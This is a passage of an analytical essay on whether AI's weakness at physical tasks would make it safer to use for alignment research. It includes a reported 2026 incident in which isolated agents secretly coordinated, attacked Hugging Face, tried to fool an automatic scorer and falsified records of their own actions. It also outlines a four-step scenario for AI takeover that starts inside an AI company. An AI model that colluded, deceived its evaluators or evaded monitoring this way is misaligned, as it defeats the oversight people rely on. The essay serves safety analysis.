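Patel changed his mind mainly because of AI's results in mathematics. AI has solved famous problems by being extremely persistent and connecting ideas from different fields, but it hasn't shown that it can ask deep new questions. Patel thinks that ability matters less in AI research, because companies mostly want a training method that works and don't need a beautiful theory of why. Trying thousands of ideas might therefore be even more valuable there than in mathematics.

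In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) also argues that progress in one narrow field would spread to others. He concedes that GPT-6 is narrow, since it can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. But it does nearly everything better than GPT-3 did, and he expects automated research to make as much progress in a single year as there was between those two models. Methods of learning also tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, to improve translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating images.

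Learning from less data is probably the most important way AI research could shorten the gap. If an AI researcher found a method that learned from a hundredth as many examples, robots would need a hundredth as many recordings. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* forecast, expects AI's inefficient use of data to disappear relatively quickly once companies have fully automated AI research (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He thinks that automation is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027.

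Cindy Wu objected that most of the work in building AGI is turning fuzzy goals into scores that a model can't game, and making the data and training environments to go with them. Patel replied that machine-learning researchers already make most of the improvements in data without needing expertise in any other field. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, had tested part of this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) by training small models using combinations of data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

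Patel says the data improved mainly because researchers became better at filtering it and at generating synthetic examples. That is encouraging for language models, which can draw on text from across the internet. Robotics has much less data to filter, and synthetic examples of handling objects are only as good as the simulator that produces them. If data matters as much for robots as it did in this small experiment, it may be the largest part of the work, and AI may speed it up less easily than the rest.

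### Work that takes its own time

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* compares the recent AI boom with the spread of the World Wide Web, which was quick because people already had computers, modems and telephone lines. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, factories were already making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, huge amounts of text had been digitized, and most non-physical work was done on computers. Companies could therefore increase the world's supply of AI computing a thousandfold from the start of 2022. Housework, by contrast, had not moved onto computers, and there was no spare stock of capable household robots.

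*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, makes a more general version of this point. It argues that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, because total AI research effort could grow at least 25-fold a year once it matches human effort, which grows by less than 5 per cent a year. Mathematics and computer science would speed up most, because researchers can advance them by reasoning or simulation, while fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments would speed up less. Research on handling objects seems to fall in between, because the experiments are cheap but the simulations are poor.

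Forethought also expects explosive industrial growth to follow, so robot production wouldn't stay slow forever. But factories take time to build, and the number of robots affects how quickly developers can collect data. Suppose robots need a billion hours of their own practice, in line with the data supplier Micro1's guess for household chores. If 10,000 robots each work 16 hours a day, they record about 58 million hours a year and need about 17 years. With 100,000 robots, it takes less than two years.

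Safety tests have a similar limit. If a robot completes *n* jobs without a serious accident, we can be 95 per cent confident that its accident rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it has fewer than one accident in 10,000 jobs, testers need

3 × 10,000 = 30,000

jobs in a row without one. At ten minutes each, this takes 5,000 hours, which is nearly seven months for one robot working day and night but about two days for 100 robots. The engineers may have to start again whenever they change the software. Rare failures make this worse, as the long wait for self-driving cars showed.

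These are good reasons to think that families will wait years for a robot that can safely use a kettle near a toddler without supervision, but weaker reasons to expect a long gap as defined here. Developers need only a few dozen robots, each with a supervisor, to test whether a robot can make coffee in most unfamiliar kitchens. They don't have to build a factory or prove an accident rate of one in 10,000 first. Collecting enough data is the most serious obstacle, and better learning methods could reduce the amount needed.

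The forecasts fit this distinction well. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast in late November. Erdil gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI would improve itself explosively on a roughly fixed supply of computing power and data over the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040. Yet he expects that by 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

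So Erdil, a prominent sceptic of an intelligence explosion, expects this part of the gap to close within about a year. He forecasts that robots will probably be folding laundry long before AI can do everything a human researcher does, which would reverse the proposed order for the highest grade of research. But folding laundry in a familiar room is easier than making coffee in any kitchen, and Erdil may not have meant the harder standard.

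Kokotajlo's forecast also implies a short gap, because he expects automated research and then superintelligence in 2027, and a superintelligence would presumably solve robotics soon afterwards. Thomas Kwa's more cautious forecast allows for a longer gap. In February 2026, he published a simple model that predicted 99 per cent automation of AI research and development in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. If he is right, robotics engineers will have several more years in which AI helps them but doesn't replace them.

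### A simple model of the lag

Some arithmetic helps to show how these views differ. Suppose that the time horizon for physical tasks is shorter than the one for research by a factor *G*, and that both double every *d* months. If the research horizon is now *h*, the physical one is *h*/*G*. It reaches *h* after *t* months, where

(*h*/*G*) × 2^(*t*/*d*) = *h*,

which gives

*t* = *d* × log₂(*G*).

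A factor of 100 is about 6.6 doublings, so with a doubling time of four months, the lag is about 27 months. The table gives the lag in months for other values.

| Doubling time | *G* = 10 | *G* = 100 | *G* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 6.6 | 13.3 | 19.9 |
| 4 months | 13.3 | 26.6 | 39.9 |
| 7 months | 23.3 | 46.5 | 69.8 |

This is an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody has measured *G* for household robots. The value of 100 is the top of METR's range for operating a computer through its screen. The doubling times have a firmer basis. *METR Time Horizons* compares METR's original estimate of seven months with a newer one of about 3.5 months for recent models, and plots a possible return to seven months by the end of 2026.

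The time horizon of AI models on software tasks took between 29 and 35 months to grow a hundredfold. Lee puts it at four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025, 45 times as long, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, 180 times as long. If physical skills improved at the same pace, a hundredfold increase would take two and a half to three years.

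But making coffee doesn't require a physical horizon as long as a research project. Let *R* be the horizon that a research task requires and *C* the horizon that coffee-making requires. When AI reaches *R* in research, its physical horizon is *R*/*G*, so the remaining lag is

*d* × log₂(*G* × *C*/*R*).

Suppose the research task takes a person 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes, and making coffee takes seven minutes. If *G* is 100, an AI that can do the research half the time has a physical horizon of 24 minutes, so it can make coffee more than half the time. If horizons double every four months, AIs would have been able to make coffee half the time about seven months earlier. On these assumptions the physical task comes first, even though the AI's physical horizon is a hundred times shorter than its research horizon.

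The order changes again if the coffee-maker has to be reliable. On METR's curve, a system needs a horizon about 30 times the length of a task to succeed 95 per cent of the time, which for coffee is 210 minutes. Going from 24 minutes to 210 takes 3.1 doublings, or about 12 and a half months. Research can more easily tolerate a 50 per cent success rate if a separate evaluator discards the failures, but a robot's failures in a kitchen can do damage that can't be discarded. Raising the standard for coffee from 50 to 95 per cent moves the result by nearly 20 months, which is more than many disagreements about the speed of AI progress would move it.

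### When the two domains grow at different rates

The model assumes that research and physical skill improve equally fast. If they don't, the physical doubling time sets the lag, because the lag begins once research has reached its target. METR estimated a doubling time of about 20 months for Tesla's driving software. At that rate, a hundredfold improvement takes 133 months, or 11 years. If research continued to double every four months, after one year it would be eight times better and physical skill 1.5 times better, so *G* would rise from 100 to about 530.

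Physical skill could also improve faster than research skill, for instance because companies have begun to collect data on a large scale. If physical skill doubled every two months, it would reach today's research level in about 13 months. It would catch up with research after 27 months if research skill kept doubling every four months.

Growth rates can also change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. If physical skill doubled every seven months for a year, and AI-led research then halved the doubling time, a hundredfold improvement would take about 29 months instead of 46.5. Some forecasters expect growth in time horizons to accelerate for another reason. Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an AI which has learned to plan and correct its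 errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. This reasoning applies to a robot that keeps losing its place in a task, but much less to one that can't grip objects.

AI may also improve faster on tests than in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can handle in practice are much shorter than popular forecasts suggest. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle at 80 per cent success grew much more slowly than METR's trend predicts. If the same is true of robots, they may score well in a simulated kitchen long before they can reliably make coffee in a real one.

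A constant *G* is a poor assumption for more basic reasons too. An AI can play a tune with a robot's hands and still be unable to load a washing machine, so one number can't describe its physical ability. The length of a task may also have little to do with how hard it is for a robot, since even a task as short as turning on a tap can be difficult. Better control software or a new tactile sensor could reduce *G* a lot in a week, and the remaining problems might then take years to solve.

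For AI that solves well-scored research problems, it seems reasonable to guess that the gap will last one to three years from late 2026, until robots can reliably make coffee in strangers' kitchens. It could last less than a year if robots need far less data than Goldberg's comparison implied, or if a good planner with ready-made skills is enough for the task. It could last much longer if robots' touch and grip improve as slowly as self-driving cars did. Nobody can calculate the gap for AI that sets the direction of research, because AI can't do that yet. Robots may well make coffee first.

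### Keeping one system as it is

All of this concerns the frontier, meaning the best AI that anyone has at the time. Progress will eventually close a gap there, but a gap in one particular system may never close, because its developer can stop training it. If nobody changes Claude Opus 4.8, it will be no better at loading a washing machine in 2036 than it is today, however good robots become.

To preserve the gap, the developer would have to freeze the network, control its tools, and prevent anyone from copying the network and retraining it elsewhere. Tools matter because a capability level includes the tools a system can use. In 2028, someone could connect the old model to an excellent new pretrained policy, and the same network could then do housework.

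A company can store an old model cheaply and run it whenever it likes, but it gives up research ability by using that model when a better one is available. If research ability doubles every four months, a frozen system falls behind the frontier by a factor of eight in a year and about 100 in 27 months. In the simple model, a developer that freezes a system for the whole length of the lag always falls behind by the factor *G*.

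Yudkowsky thought competition would allow only a short delay. In his best case, only a very few groups would have AGI for three months to two years, and they could decide during that time not to scale it up. After that, too many others would have it.

Anthropic has recently shown some willingness to wait. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical account of its policies, reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model from November until January, a delay of at least six weeks, to work on security and alignment first. It had earlier held back Claude Mythos from February to June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. Anthropic also wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one.

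Anthropic has decided to wait 14 days before using a new model for research that makes future models more capable. During that time, it will still use the model for alignment, security and safety work. So for two weeks, it uses the model much as one would use a fixed system for alignment research. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides which work counts as safety, and that outsiders can't verify the training delay. It still believes that a delay took place, because Anthropic disclosed one in its prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk. In the prospectus, Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress compared with its competitors.

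Even the four-month delay is shorter than the smallest figure in the table of lags. A longer delay would probably need an agreement. Pachocki has proposed that companies commit to common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measures, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, or would use the waiting time to find better training methods.

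Theft is another danger. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes Christiano's view that if companies built very powerful AI and held it back, there is a good chance that the systems or the methods for building them would leak or be stolen. A thief would have no reason to keep the system frozen.

An agreement to limit language models might not preserve the gap at the frontier. A limit on pretraining loss would hold back AI's research ability, but robotics companies could keep recording people's housework and training robot policies on the recordings. The gap could then close because robots caught up while the limit was still in force.

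## Would the gap make AI safer to use for alignment research?

Preserving the gap is only worthwhile if it makes the AI safer to use. The hope is that an AI that can't load a washing machine also can't run a power station or fight a war. It would then be unable to act on any goals its developers didn't intend, so people could use it for alignment research before they knew how to make it trustworthy.

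The idea that the gap would make AI safer depends on two assumptions that look doubtful: that serious harm requires physical skill, and that an AI without that skill couldn't get someone else to use theirs. It would be very convenient if the idea were right, because developers can easily see whether a model can make coffee but can't yet verify what it is trying to do.

### Borrowed hands

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that the main obstacle to an AI gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else is very likely the quality of its thinking. His remark that anyone online can hire people for physical work is part of this argument. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei similarly describes powerful AI as having no body but being able to use a computer to give people directions, order materials, and control existing robots and laboratory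 equipment.

An AI that can't find a kettle in a photograph could still pay a person who can, and would only need to supply the money and a sensible request. The model in the London flat coffee trial struggled even with a willing person to carry out its instructions, but philh was deliberately acting as a robot. A hired electrician doesn't need to be told each turn of the screwdriver.

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky imagines a huge and growing number of highly skilled people on another planet, trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and just as much about AIs without bodies, which could earn money, recruit human allies, and operate robots and military equipment remotely. People could try to unplug the servers, but he expects a large population of AIs to find some that nobody would unplug, such as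 servers rented by a human ally. He assumes from the start that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it, so his argument is only about what they could do.

Carlsmith suggested a more restricted setup to Soares. One AI would only produce designs, and its sole aim would be to get a high rating from a second system that predicts whether each design would work. The first AI would affect the world, but its designs would not be part of any plan to take over. Soares replied that anyone who can give a powerful AI such a narrow goal has already solved the hard part of alignment.

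### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through exercises in breaking into software. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, and some of the exercises were accidentally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face.

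Most of the attacking agents wanted to learn how to fool the automatic scorer. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them, which it apparently didn't. They weren't trying to seize power, and stealing the answers wasn't their main aim. One agent became an organiser and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the records the investigators examined contained falsified passages, all of them small.

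OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the wider episode lasted two months, and that the agents also got into a cluster of OpenAI's own computers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions dozens of other incidents that METR has documented across the major AI companies.

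The agents had no bodies and didn't need any, so the incident is a clear counterexample to the idea that an AI must have bodily skill to do serious unauthorised things. It is weaker evidence about takeover. Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She has in mind a takeover that begins inside an AI company:

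1. A group of agents keeps itself running there in secret.
2. It weakens the company's security and monitoring, and draws in newer, more capable models.
3. As the company hands over more of its work, the group gains control of how it develops AI.
4. Governments and armies may by then depend on these systems, which could let the group seize power outside the company.

Physical force matters only at the last step, and by then other people's machines could supply it. Cotra thinks leading agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months. The later steps are speculative. She says the July agents were trying to fool a scoring program and weren't trying very hard to hide from people.

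The incident is also uncomfortably similar to automated alignment research. Chen and colleagues' agents also had an automatic evaluator and a shared forum, although the researchers provided that forum and the agents cheated little. But in July, the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. Nobody knows in advance which alignment problems have solutions, so a large research programme would probably assign many impossible tasks.

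### Smart enough to help, too dumb to rebel

Some critics think the plan rests on an AI that can't exist, one smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel. They argue that to solve alignment, an AI would have to think for a very long time about what AIs want and why. It would also have to be good at settling conflicts between aims, because any instructions people give it will contain such conflicts. Such an AI, they say, would sooner or later examine its own aims, notice that they differ from its developers', and wonder why it should help them.

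There might be a narrow range of ability in which an AI could solve the alignment problem but couldn't defeat humanity or design a successor that could. The critics doubt that developers could build an AI within that range using today's methods, and expect competition to push them past it. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe* similarly argues that to do large-scale, novel science, an AI must be goal-directed and capable enough to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned, even if it isn't superintelligent.

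None of these steps depends on physical skill. The argument would apply even to an AI that failed at every kitchen task, so if the argument is sound, the gap doesn't make the plan safe.

The argument assumes that the AI is misaligned. Its defenders say that anyone who already had an aligned AI wouldn't need help with alignment. But aligning an AI about as good as the best human experts may be much easier than aligning a superintelligence, and the first AI could then help align the second. Even an AI that knows it is misaligned may do useful work if people check the work and limit what else it can do.

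"Solving alignment" may be too high a standard as well. Weaker AIs could help people make the next, slightly stronger system trustworthy enough to take on more of the research. The value of this depends on whether partial alignment makes a capable AI safer. The critics think it gives almost no protection until the problem is nearly solved. This seems to be the main disagreement, and the July incident doesn't settle it.

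*Can we safely automate alignment research* gives a reason to expect a period when AI can do expert alignment research but can't yet take control from humanity. Carlsmith thinks an AI capable of taking control would also be capable of this research, and would probably need to do some eventually to keep its own successors in line. If so, the ability to do the research arrives no later than the ability to take over. But it might arrive only slightly earlier, which would leave very little time to use it.

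### Will AI make itself stronger first?

Soares also objects that AIs will help with capabilities long before they help with alignment. Researchers have to understand a system to direct it, and what they learn also shows them how to improve it. He expects the inside of a language model to be a mess of coincidences and hacks. Anyone who untangled enough of it to see what the model was aiming at would notice many inefficiencies along the way. Someone else could fix those immediately, so alignment would always lag behind capabilities.

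AI already does a lot of capability work. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) cites a May estimate by OpenAI's president that AI had written 80 per cent of the company's code, and Anthropic says agents write most of the code for its new models. Nothing comparable exists for conceptual alignment research, which people can judge only by argument.

The evidence fits "long before" less well for questions that an experiment can settle. In August, agents beat the best human proposals for seven alignment failures, while the models that Owen and Bye tested fell far short of a recent human advance in training methods. The second task was probably harder, so these results don't show that alignment comes first. They do suggest that the order depends on the task, and that what a company chooses to use its agents for may matter as much as what they are good at. Their inability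 to make coffee doesn't affect that choice, because neither alignment research nor capability research requires physical work.

### Looking for safety elsewhere

Carlsmith lists scheming among the main threats to automated alignment research, along with poor evaluation and a shortage of time and other resources. He describes three ways the research could be safe despite scheming, none of which relies on the AI being physically weak.

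The simplest possibility is that the AIs don't scheme. Alignment research has a distant goal, but an AI running one experiment may need no goal beyond doing that experiment well, and it may not need to know much about its own situation. Even if AIs would scheme by default, developers might be able to detect or prevent it with help from weaker AIs.

If neither option works, people could try to get good research out of a schemer. They would have to check its work well enough to catch deliberate sabotage, make sure it wasn't holding back its best ideas, and block any other harmful actions. Carlsmith calls this very dangerous and would do it only until the research had made it possible to rule out scheming. He is more hopeful about empirical work, because other people can repeat an experiment. With a conceptual argument, a reviewer who would notice an honest mistake may miss one that the author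 has hidden.

The July agents are a problem for the first of these ideas. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to get a good score and had no long-term plan for power, yet they coordinated, tried to deceive the scorer and attacked another company. So an AI can be dangerous without scheming in Carlsmith's sense. The incident also shows how hard it is to block harmful actions, since OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. OpenAI has since strengthened its security and monitoring, so the incident isn't a fair test of what careful developers could do.

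Another problem with relying on incapacity is that an AI's good behaviour while it has no chance to rebel gives us little evidence about what it would do if it had one. Soares compares testing an AI to making Bob the pretend dictator of a town, where the neighbours can still beat him up, to find out how he would treat a country once he commanded its army. If physical weakness had kept the AI in check, its good record would be least informative when someone connected it to a capable robot.

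### Who would keep the power on?

Physical weakness offers some protection against the worst outcome. People supply the electricity, cooling and replacement chips that servers need, so AIs that killed everyone would soon stop running. This protection would last until a population of AIs could survive and grow without any humans. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes watching for that point and considers it plausible within five to ten years.

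In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon AI could become self-sufficient. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and his median is 50 years. He thinks that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is unwritten. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, partly because companies would profit from training AIs on those jobs.

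On either view, this dependence should continue after the gap closes. A robot that can make coffee in any kitchen is still far from being able to run a mine and a chip factory, so the protection could remain for years after AI passes the coffee test.

AIs' need for people offers only limited protection, however, because AIs can still control the people they need. Cotra asked Lee about an AI population kept going by a thousand unskilled people, who would wear cameras and follow instructions through earpieces. Lee thought the AIs would need tens of millions of people, and he hoped those people wouldn't put up with it. But he agreed that such a society might be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything. According to Rodriguez, Kokotajlo also sees a possible intermediate step in which superintelligences coach unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone.

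Dependence also deters an AI only if it plans ahead and wants to keep running. In July, several agents volunteered for experiments that ended their own runs, because the results would help the group. The prospect of a power cut might not deter an AI that cares so little about its own survival.

### Fifty thousand researcher-years, on paper

Suppose that a developer nevertheless decides the risk is acceptable, and has six months before the gap closes. It runs 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working ten times as fast as a person. On paper, that comes to

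10,000 × 10 × 0.5 = 50,000 researcher-years.

Ten thousand copies is a modest number. Karnofsky, using an older report by Cotra, estimated that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year. The research also needs other things that are harder to get than copies.

**Computing power for experiments.** If one researcher's experiments keep eight processors busy, 50,000 researcher-years would require 800,000 processors for six months. A developer that can spare 40,000 gets

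40,000 × 0.5 ÷ 8 = 2,500 researcher-years,

and more copies or faster thinking won't raise that figure.

The limit is much looser for experiments that need little computing power. Forty thousand processors could run about 350 million half-hour trials like those in the August experiment, but only about 58,000 attempts of 3,000 hours each, the amount that Owen and Bye allowed. Carlsmith says alignment experiments often need much less computing power than capability research, but that the amount needed could rise quickly if researchers had to compare different kinds of pretraining.

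**Duplicated ideas.** Copies of one model tend to think of the same things. If *N* copies each choose at random from *K* equally attractive ideas, the expected number of different ideas is

*K* × (1 − (1 − 1/*K*)^*N*).

If 10,000 copies each choose one of 2,000 ideas at random, they cover about 1,987 ideas, so four-fifths of the copies are repeating another copy's work. In practice some ideas are far more attractive than others, which increases the duplication. Nearly all the methods for sycophancy in August were versions of one approach, and the organiser of the July agents complained of "too many duplicate efforts". A coordinator can spread the copies out, and some repetition is useful for confirming results. If half the work is worth keeping, 1,250 researcher-years remain.

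The Hugging Face investigation shows how hard it can be for humans to check AI agents' work. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices to examine about 1,300 extremely long records of what agents had done. Reading everything themselves was "completely infeasible", according to their report as quoted by Mother Jones, so they used about $400,000 worth of AI assistance. Wijk told The Indian Express that this AI was "very credulous" and often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

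If 200 people can each check ten researcher-years of work in a year, together they can check 1,000 in six months, a fiftieth of the nominal figure. None of the inputs is measured, and the table shows how much the result changes under other assumptions.

| | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors for experiments | 10,000 | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| Researcher-years they allow | 625 | 2,500 | 12,500 |
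| Share worth keeping after duplication | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Researcher-years left | 125 | 1,250 | 10,000 |
| People checking | 50 | 200 | 500 |
| Researcher-years each can check in a year | 4 | 10 | 30 |
| **Checked researcher-years in six months** | **100** | **1,000** | **7,500** |

Even the middle figure equals the research 500 people would do in two years. But most of it would be solutions to problems that people would still have to choose, since that is the grade AI has reached. Checking is the tightest limit in all three columns, so a developer in this position should improve its checking before it runs more copies. Carlsmith suggests letting the research continue while people review it and step in only when they find a problem. That would be faster, but later work would build on unchecked results, which is reasonable only if the developer already has good grounds to trust the AI.

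### A more useful weakness

The ideal weakness would leave an AI able to do alignment research but unable to seize power. Being unable to make coffee wouldn't prevent an AI from doing the research, but it would do little to stop it from seizing power. Being bad at breaking into computers would improve safety far more, since both the July attack and the early steps of Cotra's scenario depend on that skill. Unfortunately, useful research requires much of the same skill, for example to find the holes in a monitoring system before a hostile AI does.

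An inability to cooperate in secret looks like the best candidate for a gap that would make AI safer to use for alignment research. Ngo's agent that loses coherence after a week sounds fairly safe, because it couldn't carry out a plan that takes months. But the July agents passed messages and files to one another, which kept projects going after individual agents had stopped running. Without a hidden channel, each agent would have had to start again alone. Alignment research doesn't need hidden channels, since AIs can share their findings where people can read them.

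Weakness at secret cooperation is much harder to confirm than a lack of physical skill. Anyone can see that a robot has failed to make coffee, but if monitors never catch a group of agents cooperating in secret, the agents may be unable to do it or may be very good at hiding it.
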